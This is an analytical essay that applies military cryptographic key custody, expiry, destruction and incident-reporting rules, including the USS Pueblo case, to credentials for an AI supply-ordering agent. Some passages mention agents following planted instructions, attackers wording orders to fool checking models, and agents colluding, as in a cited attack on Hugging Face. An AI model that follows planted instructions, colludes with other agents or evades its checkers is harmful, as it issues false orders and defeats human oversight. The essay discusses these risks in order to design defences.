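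Both people watch as the key goes into the radio or other equipment. If nobody can extract the key afterwards, the Navy no longer requires a second person. If somebody could extract it, the choices include having two people keep the equipment in sight, putting it behind a steel cage or bars with two locks, or watching it constantly by camera. A station that receives its next key over the air needs two people only when it loads the key encryption key, because the rekeying doesn't let anyone there extract a key.

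### Second persons and combat exceptions

A small unit may not have enough trained people, so if an Army account has fewer than three fully trained managers, the commander may appoint up to two alternates who have the clearance but haven't completed the training. These alternates can act only as the second person in a top secret transaction. They can't have a Windows login to the KMI, so they can't start a transaction while the manager is away.

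This role is hard to reconcile with the definition of two-person integrity, which requires each person to be able to spot a wrong procedure. A cleared but untrained alternate would probably notice a sergeant loading two fill devices when the paperwork listed one, but might not notice the sergeant choosing the wrong option on a screen.

Army commanders can modify the rules for users in combat zones, other dangerous areas and tactical situations. The U.S. Navy exempts mobile units, such as Marine tactical units and bomb disposal teams, while they are in the field. It also lets one person load a key into an aircraft. However, a fill device holding an unencrypted top secret key must be accompanied by two people or carried in a box with approved combination locks until it reaches the edge of the flight line. The Air Force instruction let a deployed unit without a suitable safe leave the key in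 one person's custody.

The exceptions leave people alone with keys where an enemy is most likely to capture them. Commanders presumably accept this because the second person may be needed elsewhere, and people can die if a radio has no key. The main danger in combat also comes from outside the unit, whereas two-person integrity mostly protects against insiders.

### When a second person helps

The second person has to be present at the critical moment. Pedersen describes the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which the captain left the cockpit and the co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. US airlines already kept a second person in the cockpit at all times. That person is often a flight attendant, who can open the door but may not notice a wrong instrument setting, much like the Army's untrained alternate.

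Competence matters for the same reason. The US Air Force requires people who work on nuclear weapons in a no-lone zone to know the task and be able to quickly detect a wrong or unlawful act.

The two people must also be unlikely to fail together. In the Brink's-Mat robbery of 1983, a vault near Heathrow Airport needed two guards, each of whom knew part of the combination. An employee told the robbers who the guards were, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over both until they gave in. In 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland took hostages from the households of two Northern Bank officials, who then let the gang take £26.5 million from the vault. These are extreme cases, and a second person would still stop most thieves who work alone. A more ordinary problem is that two people who always work together may become friends and stop checking each other. Pedersen cites advice from the International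 Atomic Energy Agency to rotate team members to reduce complacency.

### Which of the agent's credentials need two people

The U.S. Navy normally requires two-person integrity only for top secret keys. The supply agent runs on a SECRET network, so under this rule none of its credentials would require a second person. But classification mainly reflects the harm that disclosure would do, and someone could also do harm by using the agent's credentials to authorise false orders. It makes more sense to decide whether an act requires a second person by how much damage one person could do with it and how often it occurs.

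Two people should be in the room when the signing key that issues the credentials is created, as they would be for a top secret key. This might happen only once a year, and a secret copy would be as dangerous as a stolen key. Two people should also be present when somebody backs up the key or moves the hardware that holds it.

Widening the agent's authority should also require two people. This includes adding a machine to the list of those allowed to run the agent, giving the agent access to another system, or raising the broker's limit of 50 batteries. There might be a few such changes a month. Dual authorization is enough for these changes, because both people need to agree but don't need to be in the same room.

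The second administrator could repeat the work separately instead of just clicking "approve". Pedersen describes ISE-T, an experimental system in which two administrators make the same change on separate copies of a computer system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. In a test, the researchers asked users to install a back door, a hidden way into the system. No two users chose the same method, so ISE-T detected every attempt. The test is weak evidence about conspirators, who could agree on a method beforehand. But for the supply agent, two administrators working separately from the same written request would probably catch more mistakes than if one reviewed the other's finished work.

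One person should be able to stop the agent or reduce its authority. Under the NIST control on dual authorization, as G5 Cybersecurity reproduces it, organisations should consider the risk of requiring two approvals when an immediate response is necessary. If the watch supervisor sees false orders going out at three in the morning, thousands of batteries could be lost in the time it takes to find a second person. One malicious supervisor could halt resupply, but people would soon notice, and two people could start it again.

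### Two out of three

Requiring the same two people to approve every change prevents either from acting alone, but the system stops if one of them is ill or refuses. In 2008, Terry Childs, the only administrator with the access keys to San Francisco's computer networks, locked the city out and at first wouldn't hand them over.

A k-of-n arrangement solves this by authorising n people and requiring any k of them to act. Suppose a supply officer, a security officer and a network officer can approve changes to the agent's permissions, and any two are enough. No officer can make a change alone or block the other two. If each is available 90 percent of the time and their absences are unrelated, two particular officers are both available 81 percent of the time, but at least two of the three are available about 97 percent of the time. But three pairs of officers could now conspire, instead of one.

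The simplest way to do this is for the identity server to store the three officers' public keys and accept a change only if it has two valid signatures. The log then shows who approved the change. But an intruder who controls the server may be able to switch off this check.

Another way is to divide the key itself. Pedersen describes a method that Adi Shamir proposed in 1979. For example, if the secret is 42, a line can start at that height and rise by 17 with each step to the right. It reaches 59 after one step, 76 after two and 93 after three, and each officer receives one of these points as a share. Any two officers can use their points to work out the line and its starting height, but one point could lie on any number of lines. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain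 names, protects a recovery key in this way and needs at least five shareholders to reconstruct it.

To use a divided key, the officers have to combine their shares on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy the whole key. With a threshold signature, each officer's device instead produces part of a signature from its own share, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature without anyone reassembling the key.

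In the example, the first and third officers could recover 42 by multiplying 59 by 1.5 and subtracting half of 93. Suppose signing a particular message means multiplying the key by 10. The first officer's device calculates 15 times 59, which is 885, and the third's calculates 5 times 93, which is 465. The difference is 420, the same result as multiplying the whole key by 10. Real schemes add random numbers so that nobody can work backwards from these results to the shares.

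The identity server makes 19,200 signatures a day, too many for people to take part in each one. But the three officers could hold shares of a more senior key and use it about once a year to certify the server's signing key. For changes to permissions, two separate signatures are probably better than a threshold signature, which usually doesn't show which officers took part.

### Why two people shouldn't approve every order

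If each copy of the supply agent placed one order every 15 minutes, the 200 copies would place 19,200 orders a day, or one every 4.5 seconds. If two people each spent 30 seconds on every order, they would need 320 hours of work a day, which would fill eight-hour shifts for 40 people.

Even with forty people, the checks would probably be poor. If one order in 10,000 is bad, a checker who approved everything unread would be right 99.99 percent of the time. There would be about two bad orders a day, so most checkers would finish a shift without seeing one.

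In NIST's post on agents, Fisher and Galluzzo warn against relying on such approvals and call the problem consent fatigue. They compare it to attacks that flood a person's phone with login requests until the person blindly approves one. Once people approve requests without reading them, approval no longer makes anyone accountable. If two people approve a bad order without reading it, the log could even mislead an investigator into thinking that both had judged it reasonable.

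The two NIST authors don't say how many requests a person can handle, and the number surely depends on the work. As one possible remedy, they mention having a person approve a "flight plan" of the agent's actions in advance. A supply officer could approve a daily plan that lists the depots, the types of item and the total quantities, and the broker could send any order outside it to two people. If there were 20 such orders a day and each person spent five minutes on each, the checks would take three hours and 20 minutes of work in total. This wouldn't catch a false order that fits the plan, but the checkers would have time to think about the unusual orders.

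### A second AI agent as the checker

A second AI agent could check all 19,200 orders at any hour without lapses in attention, and tests could show how good it is at finding bad orders. It is harder to know whether the second agent would make the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of bad orders. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same order 1 percent of the time (10 percent of 10 percent). Now suppose a shared cause, such as a phrase both misread, makes them miss the same 5 percent of bad orders. Each still misses 10 percent overall, so each must miss about 5.3 percent of the remaining orders (5 divided by 95). Both miss the same order by coincidence in only about 0.3 percent of all cases, but the shared cause adds 5 percent, for a total of about 5.3 percent. Out of 1,000 bad orders, about 53 would get past both checkers instead of 10.

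| Number of checkers | Bad orders missed by all, if mistakes are unrelated | Bad orders missed by all, if a shared cause blinds them in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A third checker barely helps when the checkers' misses share a cause. Reducing the rate of that shared cause from 5 percent to 1 percent would help much more, since two checkers would then miss only about 1.8 percent of errors. The same arithmetic applies to people, such as two clerks who learned the same wrong procedure on the same course.

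These figures describe accidental errors. An attacker who found wording that fooled both agents would use it every time, and the joint failure rate for those orders could be close to 100 percent. A second copy of the supply agent's model would be especially vulnerable to this attack.

The obvious improvement is to use a model from another company. Its developers would have trained it differently, so it may have different weaknesses, and a faulty update to one model wouldn't affect the other. An attacker would also have to find wording that works on both.

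On the other hand, companies train their models on much of the same public text, and attacks designed for one model sometimes work on others. A second model also has to go through security approval for the classified network, and if it is less capable, it may reject many good orders. Most importantly, using two different models doesn't help if both read the same false record. If a stock record wrongly shows that a depot has no batteries, two excellent models from different companies may both conclude that it needs some.

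Using a different model for the checker is therefore worthwhile if the network can support it, but giving the checker different evidence would probably help more. The checker could compare each order with the depot's past consumption and latest physical count, without seeing the free text where someone might plant an instruction. A conventional program, which can't follow planted instructions, could do much of this. The two agents also shouldn't be able to message each other, since agents can cooperate in harmful ways, as OpenAI's did in their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

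With these precautions, a second agent could usefully check individual orders and refer doubtful ones to people. It shouldn't replace either person when somebody creates a signing key or widens the first agent's authority, because those acts are rare enough for people to check properly and somebody has to answer for them. A different office, with its own administrators, should run the checking agent. If the same administrator ran both agents, that person could change the instructions of both, and the two approvals would represent only one person's decision.

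## Replacing and destroying keys on schedule

Requiring two people at the safe makes it harder to copy a key, but an account manager can never be certain that nobody has copied one. Every traffic key therefore has a cryptoperiod, a limited time during which it may be used. When that time ends, users switch to a new key and the old one is destroyed.

### Why keys expire

Suppose the division's thirty radios send 200 messages a day. An enemy who has recorded them all and then steals a key that was used for a month can read about 6,000. If the operators change keys every day, one stolen key exposes only 200. Frequent changes also give codebreakers fewer messages encrypted under any one key, although with modern algorithms theft is probably the greater danger.

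A key's end date matters most when someone has stolen the key and nobody has noticed. A controlling authority who hears of the theft can replace the key early, but otherwise the thief can keep reading messages until the scheduled change. To read new messages after that, the thief has to steal the next key and risk getting caught.

Key changes also protect a net after an enemy captures some of its equipment. According to the Department of Defense, NSA expected forces to lose tactical encryption equipment occasionally and relied on daily key changes to keep their communications secure.

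Shorter periods have a price. Each change requires another delivery, which somebody could intercept, and gives operators another chance to load the wrong edition.

### Cryptoperiods in use

Key tape used by the U.S. Navy carries a two-letter code whose second letter gives the cryptoperiod of each segment. The period can be a day, a week, a month, three months, six months or a year. One letter is for special missions of up to 24 hours, and another means that the key has no prescribed period.

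The Department of the Army sets the life of a transfer key partly by how widely the unit uses it. The key usually lasts a year in a small network and a quarter in an extensive one. It also lasts a quarter if the unit sends the wrapped keys by secure means other than a secure telephone or another approved device.

Each KMI account has keys on two schedules. The asymmetric key that identifies the account lasts a year before the account has to renew it. The account's credentials, which are pairs of public and private keys that protect other keys in transit between accounts, last a month. The account can create up to 12 of them, presumably one for each month. The supply agent similarly has a registered identity that may last for months and credentials that last 15 minutes.

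Some renewals need a person to start them. On the Navy's older equipment, the key that encrypts the account's database expires after three months, and the account manager must start the changeover at least every 92 days.

### Regular, irregular and emergency supersession

A Navy key is in reserve until its period begins, effective while people may use it, and superseded afterwards. Supersession is regular if the controlling authority has set the date in advance. A monthly key tape goes out of use on the first day of the next month, and ten-day material on the 11th, 21st and 31st.

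Under irregular supersession, users replace keys according to use. The usual example is a one-time pad, a set of random keys that each encrypt only one message. Users destroy each key after using it. Emergency supersession is an unplanned replacement, usually because somebody has compromised the key.

The supply agent's ordinary credentials follow the regular pattern, but the irregular pattern might suit its unusual orders. When an officer approves an order above the broker's limit, the authorisation server could issue a token that the ordering system accepts only once. The token would be useless to anyone who stole it after the order went through. A thief who used it first could place one order, but the ordering system would then refuse the genuine order, which would reveal the theft. If the token also listed the item, quantity and depot, the thief could place only the order that the officer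 had approved.

### Routine destruction

A superseded traffic key can still decrypt recorded messages. The Department of the Army therefore tells account managers to destroy keying material, including users' copies, within 12 hours of supersession unless they have other written guidance.

The old U.S. Air Force instruction had the same limit for used keys, with some exceptions. A local commander could grant an extension of up to 24 hours if, for example, the destruction machine had broken down. Offices that closed on weekends could wait until the next duty day. Crews on long-haul military flights kept their used keys in secure storage until they reached a place with equipment to destroy them.

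Users can also destroy a key too soon. Air Force users needed instructions to destroy a key before its supersession date. Army users report a faulty key and wait for instructions instead of destroying it, presumably because NSA may want to know what went wrong.

A destruction official destroys the keys in front of a witness. Both need a clearance for the material, and the Army requires both to stay throughout. Under the Air Force instruction, they burned paper keys to white ash or chopped them into pieces no larger than five millimetres. They signed the destruction report only after checking the machine and the area around it for stray pieces, and the user kept the report for two years. In tactical or emergency conditions, the official could let the witness examine only the front cover. The report was then good evidence that a document with that cover had been destroyed, but weaker evidence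 that all its pages had been.

An operator destroys an electronic key by zeroizing the equipment that holds it, which overwrites the key. The Army requires its staff to destroy all unencrypted copies within 12 hours after a new key supersedes the old one. They may reuse the disk or other medium, but it keeps the classification of the most sensitive key it has ever held, which suggests that the Army doesn't fully trust ordinary erasure.

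### Erasing the key that protects other keys

Copies of the encrypted traffic key that the account e-mailed to the company may remain on mail servers, workstations and disks, and nobody can be sure of finding them all. The transfer key that decrypts them exists in far fewer places, such as the account's key processor and the company's fill device. Once staff have zeroized the transfer key in all of those places, nobody can decrypt the remaining copies of the traffic key. The Department of the Army accepts this as destruction of both the transfer key and the keys encrypted under it.

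The method fails if anyone overlooks a copy of the transfer key, for example in a spare fill device. It also has no effect on red copies, so the operators still have to zeroize the traffic key in all thirty radios.

The delay may be a bigger weakness. With a yearly transfer key, someone who has that key in December can still open a file from January, ten months after the traffic key inside it went out of use. A thief who took the fill device in December and also got into the mail server might recover a whole year's traffic keys. A quarterly transfer key would limit the loss to three keys.

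### Emergency destruction and USS Pueblo

A unit that is about to be overrun may not have time to destroy everything, so it needs an order of priority. *Emergency Destruction*, an undated text from an Army course, puts superseded and current keys first. Top secret keys that take effect within the next 30 days rank lower, followed by less classified ones, then equipment manuals and the equipment. Old keys rank above future ones because the controlling authority can replace a future key before anyone uses it, but nobody can take back a message already sent under an old one.

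USS Pueblo, a US Navy intelligence ship, was badly prepared for emergency destruction when North Korea captured it on 23 January 1968. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969) gives a detailed account, based on interviews with the crew after their release.

Before the ship left Japan, its command told the crew to unload various systems and keep keys only for January, February and March. But the November and December keys were still aboard. Navy rules required the custodian to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month, so the November keys were 39 days overdue and the December keys eight. Washington had mailed a list of the material to destroy, but the post office had returned it undelivered. The custodian should have destroyed the keys without the list but did not, so the ship had 36 books of key cards instead of the six it was supposed to keep.

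The order to destroy everything came after the North Koreans opened fire. The ship's emergency plan assigned nobody to the safe that held most of the keys, and the custodian didn't head for it until about ten minutes later. Crew members tried to burn papers indoors, but there was too much smoke, so they moved to the open deck. Most of those who helped had never worked with cryptographic material.

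They continued the destruction for 15 to 20 minutes, including about ten minutes of burning, until gunfire wounded several of them, one fatally. They then almost stopped destroying keys, although the North Koreans took about another half hour to board. They left two bags on the deck that they had meant to throw overboard.

NSA could account for the destruction of only two of the 36 books, and probably part of a third. Because the crew couldn't say which keys had burned, NSA had to assume that North Korea had all of them. It positively identified only three documents as destroyed, all from the radio shack. Someone had tied them to a toolbox and thrown them into the sea.

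Replacing the ship's keys reduced the harm to later messages. On 24 January, every station that shared the ship's main systems received an order to stop using those keys, and all the reserve keys had been replaced by 1 March. Messages from 1 to 24 January were exposed. NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) calls this exposure largely academic, because North Korea had apparently also captured the decrypted messages.

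The old keys were a more serious loss, because they exposed messages that other stations had sent in November and December. *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise*, an early Department of Defense analysis, had concluded that changing the keys promptly prevented any harm to the security of US communications. Officials assumed that the custodian had destroyed the old keys on time, so nobody reviewed the older messages. By the time the crew came home eleven months later and corrected that assumption, much of the broadcast traffic no longer existed, so NSA could not assess the damage.

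NSA doubted that North Korea could exploit the old keys but thought the Soviet Union could, if it had obtained them and had recorded the traffic with accurate times. According to the National Security Archive, a North Korean aircraft flew almost 800 pounds of cargo to Moscow a few days after the capture, and officials speculated that some of it came from the ship.

NSA concluded that the capture of the USS Pueblo would have done negligible damage to US cryptography if the ship had carried only authorised material and the crew had practised destroying it. This was too optimistic, because NSA believed the captured machines were of little use without current keys, and John Walker was selling such keys to the Soviets. *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, dates his spying from December 1967. Changing keys daily gave little protection against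 someone who could sell each new one.

At a post that runs the supply agent, emergency destruction could be much quicker. If the server's disks are encrypted and a security chip holds the disk key, one command can erase that key and make the stock records unreadable in about a second. The post should erase the signing key of any local identity server at the same time. It can ignore old credentials, because no system still accepts them. The post would still need a named person to give the command, regular practice, and a copy of the records elsewhere in case of a false alarm.

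### What a thief can do in seven and a half minutes

A credential stolen at a random moment in its life has, on average, half of that life left. The table is based on a thief who makes one request a second.

| Lifetime | Average time left | Requests in that time | Credentials a day for 200 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 1,296,000 | About 7 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 43,200 | 200 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1,800 | 4,800 |
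| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 450 | 19,200 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 30 | 288,000 |

Shortening a credential's lifetime from 30 days to 15 minutes reduces the time a thief can use it by a factor of 2,880. But the thief can still take 450 actions in those 15 minutes, as many as a clerk placing an order every two minutes would take in 15 hours.

The average can also be too low. A thief who waits for a renewal and takes the new credential immediately gets the full 15 minutes, or 900 actions. Many servers also accept a credential for a few minutes after it expires, because clocks differ slightly. A five-minute allowance raises the average from 450 actions to 750.

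Shorter lifetimes would help, but the identity server would have to issue more credentials and would have less time to recover from a fault. Limiting the rate of orders would probably help more. If each copy of the supply agent needs to place only one order every 15 minutes, the ordering system can refuse any more, so the thief could get at most one order through. That order might make the genuine copy's next one fail, which would alert the supply section. The thief could still read hundreds of stock records, so the database needs its own limit.

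### Expiry and an agent that renews

These figures hold only if the thief can't get another credential. But attestation checks only which program is requesting a credential, so a copy of the agent following a planted instruction, or an intruder who controls the machine, can keep renewing credentials for as long as the agent's registration lasts.

The registration should therefore expire too. The identity server could renew credentials only until the eight-hour watch ends, and the next watch supervisor would have to sign before it renewed any more. If a copy went wrong at a random moment, it would have four hours on average before the next signature. This works only if the supervisor checks what the agent has ordered before signing. If the supervisor forgot to sign, all 200 copies would stop, so the server should give a warning well before the watch ends.

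Software could make a cruder check at each renewal. If copy 57 had ordered ten times its usual quantity in the last hour, the server could refuse its next credential and call the supervisor. An agent that placed orders of the usual size for the wrong depot would pass this check.

### Expiry and revocation

Revocation withdraws a credential before its end date. Someone first has to discover a problem, and then every system that accepts the credential has to receive notice of the revocation. Expiry requires neither step, because each system only has to compare the credential's end date with its own clock.

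Certification authorities traditionally publish lists of revoked certificates, which other systems download periodically. A daily list is of little use for revoking a 15-minute credential, which will usually have expired before the list appears. The ordering system could instead check with the issuer every time it sees a credential. It would learn of revocations sooner, but the supply agent's requests would add about 1.5 million queries a day. If the system couldn't reach the issuer, it would also have to either refuse everyone or accept credentials it couldn't check.

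Operators of short-lived credentials often cut off access only by refusing the next renewal. This leaves a thief with 7.5 minutes on average, which may be acceptable for one copy. If all 200 copies had gone wrong and each acted once a second, they would perform 90,000 actions in that time. The watch supervisor therefore also needs a way to block the agent at the ordering system and the stock database. Those systems could list blocked identities instead of individual credentials, which would limit the list to 200 entries for the supply agent.

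### Ships and posts that lose their link

Suppose two copies of the agent run on a ship that loses its satellite link for ten days. If their identity server is ashore, both stop within 15 minutes even though nothing is wrong with them. If the server is on the ship, they keep working, but a revocation from shore can't reach the ship's systems.

Armed forces deal with lost links by supplying keys in advance. The Pueblo had authority to carry keys for February and March as well as January, and the old U.S. Air Force instruction let aircraft on extended missions carry up to three months of future keys. The U.S. Navy strongly encourages units to renew their account's yearly key before deploying if it would expire while they are away. Carrying more keys lets a unit communicate for longer without resupply, but they all have to be replaced if an enemy captures the unit.

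The ship's identity server could similarly receive a 30-day certificate that lets it issue 15-minute credentials on board. Orders for the shore would wait in a queue until the link came back. The shore ordering system would then check each order against its current list of blocked identities before shipping anything. Revocation would work for these orders even if the ship had not received the notice, because only the system that acts on the order needs it. It would not stop a bad agent from changing the ship's own stock records, so the ship's supply officer needs a switch on board to disable the agent.

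The credential for a queued order will have expired by the time the order arrives, so the shore system has to check whether the credential was valid when the agent signed the order. A thief with an old private key could then backdate a false order. To prevent that, the ship's server could add its own signature, the time and a sequence number to each order as it joins the queue. The server's clock then needs protection, since anyone who could set it back might make expired credentials work again.

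At an unattended post, a captor may have plenty of time. The Navy allows only currently effective keys at unattended communications sites. If guards would take more than 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, the site must use encryption equipment that can be zeroized remotely. But an intruder can block the zeroize command by cutting the link first.

A machine could instead erase its own keys after a set time without contact, but an enemy could then halt resupply by jamming the link for that long. A limit of a few hours might suit an isolated relay station that carries no urgent traffic, while a supply post near the front might need several days.

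### Credentials in logs and backups

Nobody can witness the destruction of copies that nobody knows about, such as a credential in an old transcript, crash report or backup.

This isn't a serious problem for most of the supply agent's credentials, because expiry largely replaces destruction. That works only if every system rejects expired tokens, which a tester can check by presenting one to each system.

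Secrets that last longer need more care. A static API key works until somebody revokes it at the service that accepts it, so deleting the file that contains it achieves little. To retire a signing key, an administrator has to erase the private half and remove the public half from every system's list of trusted keys. If one system still trusted the public half, somebody with a forgotten backup of the private half could forge new tokens with any expiry date. Keys that encrypt stored data are most like traffic keys, because they can decrypt old records for as long as a copy of those records exists.

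Deleting a file may not remove the secret stored in it, because deletion often removes only the entry the computer uses to find the file. Solid-state drives tend to write new data to a different place, so overwriting a file can leave the old version intact.

The Army's method for black keys works here too. The organisation could encrypt each month's logs under a separate key held in a hardware device, and erase that key when it no longer needs the logs, making every backup of them unreadable. But the key would have to last until the auditors had finished with the logs, which could be two years or more, and anyone who could read the logs in that time could find the secrets in them. It is safer to keep secrets out of the logs and record each credential's serial number instead.

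A destruction official and a witness could still sign a report that a signing key stored in hardware has been destroyed. They could record the device's serial number, the time, and a failed attempt to sign with the erased key. They would have to check the device and any authorised backups, because a failed attempt on one device doesn't show that copies on others have been erased.

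## Reporting a compromise and recovering from it

If a sailor finds a key tape after two people have signed a report that it was destroyed, the ship must report a COMSEC incident, which is an event that could jeopardise the security of COMSEC material. NSA runs a national system for these reports so that the responsible officials can limit the damage and look for patterns across many units.

The U.S. Navy's 2017 manual contains detailed public rules, but the Navy wrote it for the older key management system. The U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Incidents* (1995) is no longer in force. A later edition, *Reporting COMSEC Deviations* (2000), shows how the Air Force changed its rules. Newer rules may differ from all three.

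### Three categories of incident

The U.S. Navy classifies incidents as physical, cryptographic or personnel. In a physical incident, somebody loses, copies or tampers with cryptographic material, or gets access to it without authority. Examples include a missing key tape, a package with a damaged inner wrapper, and one person left alone with a top secret key. Failing to review the audit records of encryption equipment at least every six months also counts as a physical incident.

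A cryptographic incident occurs when people use keys or equipment in a way that may weaken the encryption. Examples include continuing to use a key after it expires and transmitting on equipment that has failed its alarm check. Using a key for anything but its intended purpose without NSA's permission also counts. The U.S. Air Force gave the example of using a test key for real operations.

Personnel incidents involve people who know about the keys or have access to them, and include espionage, defection and capture. The Navy also counts deliberate falsification of COMSEC records as a personnel incident, whereas the Air Force counted it as a physical one. The category determines who evaluates the report. NSA evaluates cryptographic and personnel incidents, while the controlling authority usually evaluates a physical incident involving its own traditional keys.

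### Practices dangerous to security

A practice dangerous to security is a lesser fault that could endanger keys if repeated. The U.S. Navy's examples include destroying an electronic key late and issuing a paper key to its users more than 30 days before it takes effect. The unit must document the fault within 72 hours. It usually tells only its own commanding officer, but it must report a few kinds of fault to outside offices, such as the accidental destruction of a key that needs replacing.

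The rules separating incidents from dangerous practices have changed. The U.S. Air Force stopped counting dangerous practices as incidents in 1995. In 2000, it classed problems with classified material of accounting codes 4 and 7 as dangerous practices, but the Navy's 2017 rules for incidents cover locally generated keys. The key for the division's thirty radios has code 7, so its loss would have been an incident under the Navy's rules and only a dangerous practice under the Air Force's. The Navy's approach seems better here, because a key's accounting code doesn't indicate how much harm its loss would do.

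### Filing the report

Under the U.S. Air Force's rules of 2000, a user who suspected a problem first secured the material and then told the officer responsible for the section's keys. That officer gathered the readily available facts and told the unit's commander and the account manager, who sent the report. The unit that discovers an incident has to report it even if another unit caused it. For example, according to the U.S. Navy, the recipient usually reports that a sender used an unapproved shipping method.

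Each deadline in the table runs from the discovery of the incident.

| Key involved | Air Force, 1995 | Air Force, 2000 | Navy, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use now | 4 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Takes effect within 15 days | 24 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Takes effect later, in reserve, or already superseded | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Any other material | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

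In the two later sets of rules, units must also report espionage, tampering or unauthorised copying within 24 hours, however old the key is. The Navy does not let units delay a report because an investigation is unfinished. If an ordinary message might alert a suspect, the unit contacts NSA or the Navy's central COMSEC office by other secure means.

The Navy's initial report identifies the account and the exact key, down to the segments of tape. It lists the people involved by position and clearance, and names them only in personnel incidents. It then describes the events in order, what the unit has done to limit the damage, and whether anybody is investigating. For a lost item, the unit explains when it was last seen, where the unit has searched, and whether it could have gone out with the waste. The report also gives the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions.

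In the manual's sample report, a spot check on the fictional USS Shellback finds that one of two sailors has left the radio room and that nobody has properly locked the safe. One person has had access to the keys for about ten minutes. The crew counts everything and finds nothing missing, but still reports the incident.

A unit sends an amplifying report when it learns something significant. The evaluating official may also ask for a final report, which is due within 30 days. To encourage reporting, the Navy advises commanders not to discipline people who report an incident unless they caused it through wilful or gross neglect.

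### Judging whether a compromise occurred

An annex to the U.S. Navy's manual gives the controlling authority 24 hours to evaluate the most urgent reports, 48 hours for the next group and five working days for the rest. The manual's chapter on incidents allows ten working days for an assessment.

The Navy has two verdicts, "compromise" and "no compromise", and the official chooses between them on the balance of the evidence. In 1995 the U.S. Air Force had a third, "compromise cannot be ruled out", for cases where an unauthorised person could have got the material but nobody could show that they had. The third verdict describes many cases more accurately, but having only two makes the official commit to an answer, which is more useful to people who need to know whether they can trust the key.

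Unauthorised access counts as a compromise if the person had the ability and the opportunity to learn the details. Leaving a repairman alone with an open key book is a compromise even if he says he never looked at it. There is no compromise if a cleared sailor watched him the whole time. When someone with access to keys goes absent without leave, the Navy usually rules "no compromise", but the unit must check every item that person could have reached.

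A lost key is a compromise under both services' guidelines, even if it is found later, unless the unit can show that it was held securely the whole time. If a required record of destruction or transfer is missing, the Navy treats the material itself as lost.

A missing key is presumed compromised, even though most missing keys have probably been lost through bad paperwork rather than theft. Listening leaves no trace, so evidence of theft may appear only after the enemy has acted on the messages. The unit that lost the key also has an interest in finding an innocent explanation. If it could wait for proof before reporting, the other stations on the net would keep using the key without knowing the risk.

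Replacing keys after every clerical error wastes a lot of work. The U.S. Air Force largely addressed this problem in 1995 by separating the verdict on whether a key was compromised from the decision to replace it. A controlling authority could replace a key as a precaution before anyone reached a verdict, or decide after a verdict of "compromise" that replacement was not worthwhile. A presumption of compromise therefore guarantees that the controlling authority hears about the loss but leaves it free to decide how to respond.

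### Replacing the key and reviewing old messages

Suppose an enemy patrol captures a fill device that holds the key for the thirty radios. The controlling authority can warn everyone who holds the key that it may be compromised and tell them to use it as little as possible. The U.S. Navy calls this warning a hazardous condition notice, which must include an end date. If the evidence is strong, the controlling authority can skip the notice and order an emergency supersession.

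Before doing so, the controlling authority has to find out how many stations already hold the next edition, how quickly NSA can supply more, and how long it will take to reach everyone. The Navy's sample order responds to the loss of a fill device and its ignition key. Under the order, holders stop using the current edition on 7 March and start the next one, presumably meant for April, at its seventh daily segment. They destroy the first six segments unused. The edition after that then covers April, so the reserve is a month shorter and somebody has to send more.

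The Navy recommends testing the plan in advance, because an unscheduled key change is extremely difficult in a large net and tends to cause confusion. Asymmetric keys are easier to withdraw. When one is compromised, NSA adds its identification number to a list of compromised keys, and other holders can keep their own.

The controlling authority may order a traffic review to find out what an enemy could have learned from the old messages. Under the U.S. Air Force's 1995 rules, the account manager identified the messages encrypted with the compromised key and told the people who had written them. Commanders then read the messages, changed their own plans if necessary, and told the next headquarters about any that affected major operations. The messages stayed classified even if an enemy had probably read them. For voice radio, the Air Force considered a formal review impractical and told users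 to assume that the enemy might have heard everything.

### When replacement is unsafe or impossible

Some of the thirty radios may not have the next key. The account can encrypt it and send it to them over the air, or somebody can drive it out to them. Sending it over the air is dangerous if the captured device also held the key encryption key, because the enemy could then decrypt the new traffic key.

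The U.S. Navy gives the controlling authority four choices if it cannot supply everyone in time.

One option is to exclude the stations that do not have the new key. If 26 radios have it and four do not, the 26 switch and the four lose contact. This protects most of the net, but the four may be the stations nearest the enemy and most in need of help.

The controlling authority can also suspend the whole net until the new key arrives. This stops the enemy from learning anything more from the net, but it also prevents the soldiers who depend on it from using it.

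Extending the current key helps mainly when the lost key has not yet taken effect. If next week's key goes missing, the net can keep using this week's while a replacement is on its way. The Navy lets a controlling authority extend a key for machine encryption by up to seven days, or up to 30 days in a tactical environment. Longer extensions need NSA's approval.

As a last resort, the net can keep using the compromised key. The Navy allows this if the key will expire before anyone could complete an emergency change, if a change would seriously harm operations, or if there is no replacement. The controlling authority must warn the stations and tell them to transmit as little as possible. The stations would also be wise to confirm any unusual order by another route, in case the enemy sent it.

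Whether to keep using a compromised key depends on whether the enemy can exploit it before the messages lose their value. If an attack starts in an hour and the enemy needs a day to get the key out of the device, silence is probably more dangerous than using the key. If the net carries next month's plans, using the key is probably more dangerous.

### What over-reporting costs

Each report takes staff time. In 2000, the U.S. Air Force required six documents for an incident, from the initial report to the notice that closed the case. The commander also had 72 hours to appoint an uninvolved inquiry official, who could not take leave or do other duties until the inquiry was complete.

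Suppose the same procedure applied to the supply agent, and one order in 10,000 set off an alarm. At 19,200 orders a day, this would produce about 700 cases and 4,200 documents a year. The model appointment letter in the 1995 rules gave the official 15 days from the initial report. If every inquiry took that long, about 29 would be open at any time.

Too many reports also make it harder to notice the serious ones, and can lead to unnecessary key changes, each with a chance of error. There appear to be no public figures on how often this happens with military keys. The services seem to have recognised the problem, because they stopped classing minor faults as incidents and made other allowances. The U.S. Navy lets a unit combine several incidents of the same category in one report if it finds them in a single inspection. In a war, a unit that loses a key due for replacement within 48 hours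 doesn't have to report the loss unless it suspects espionage.

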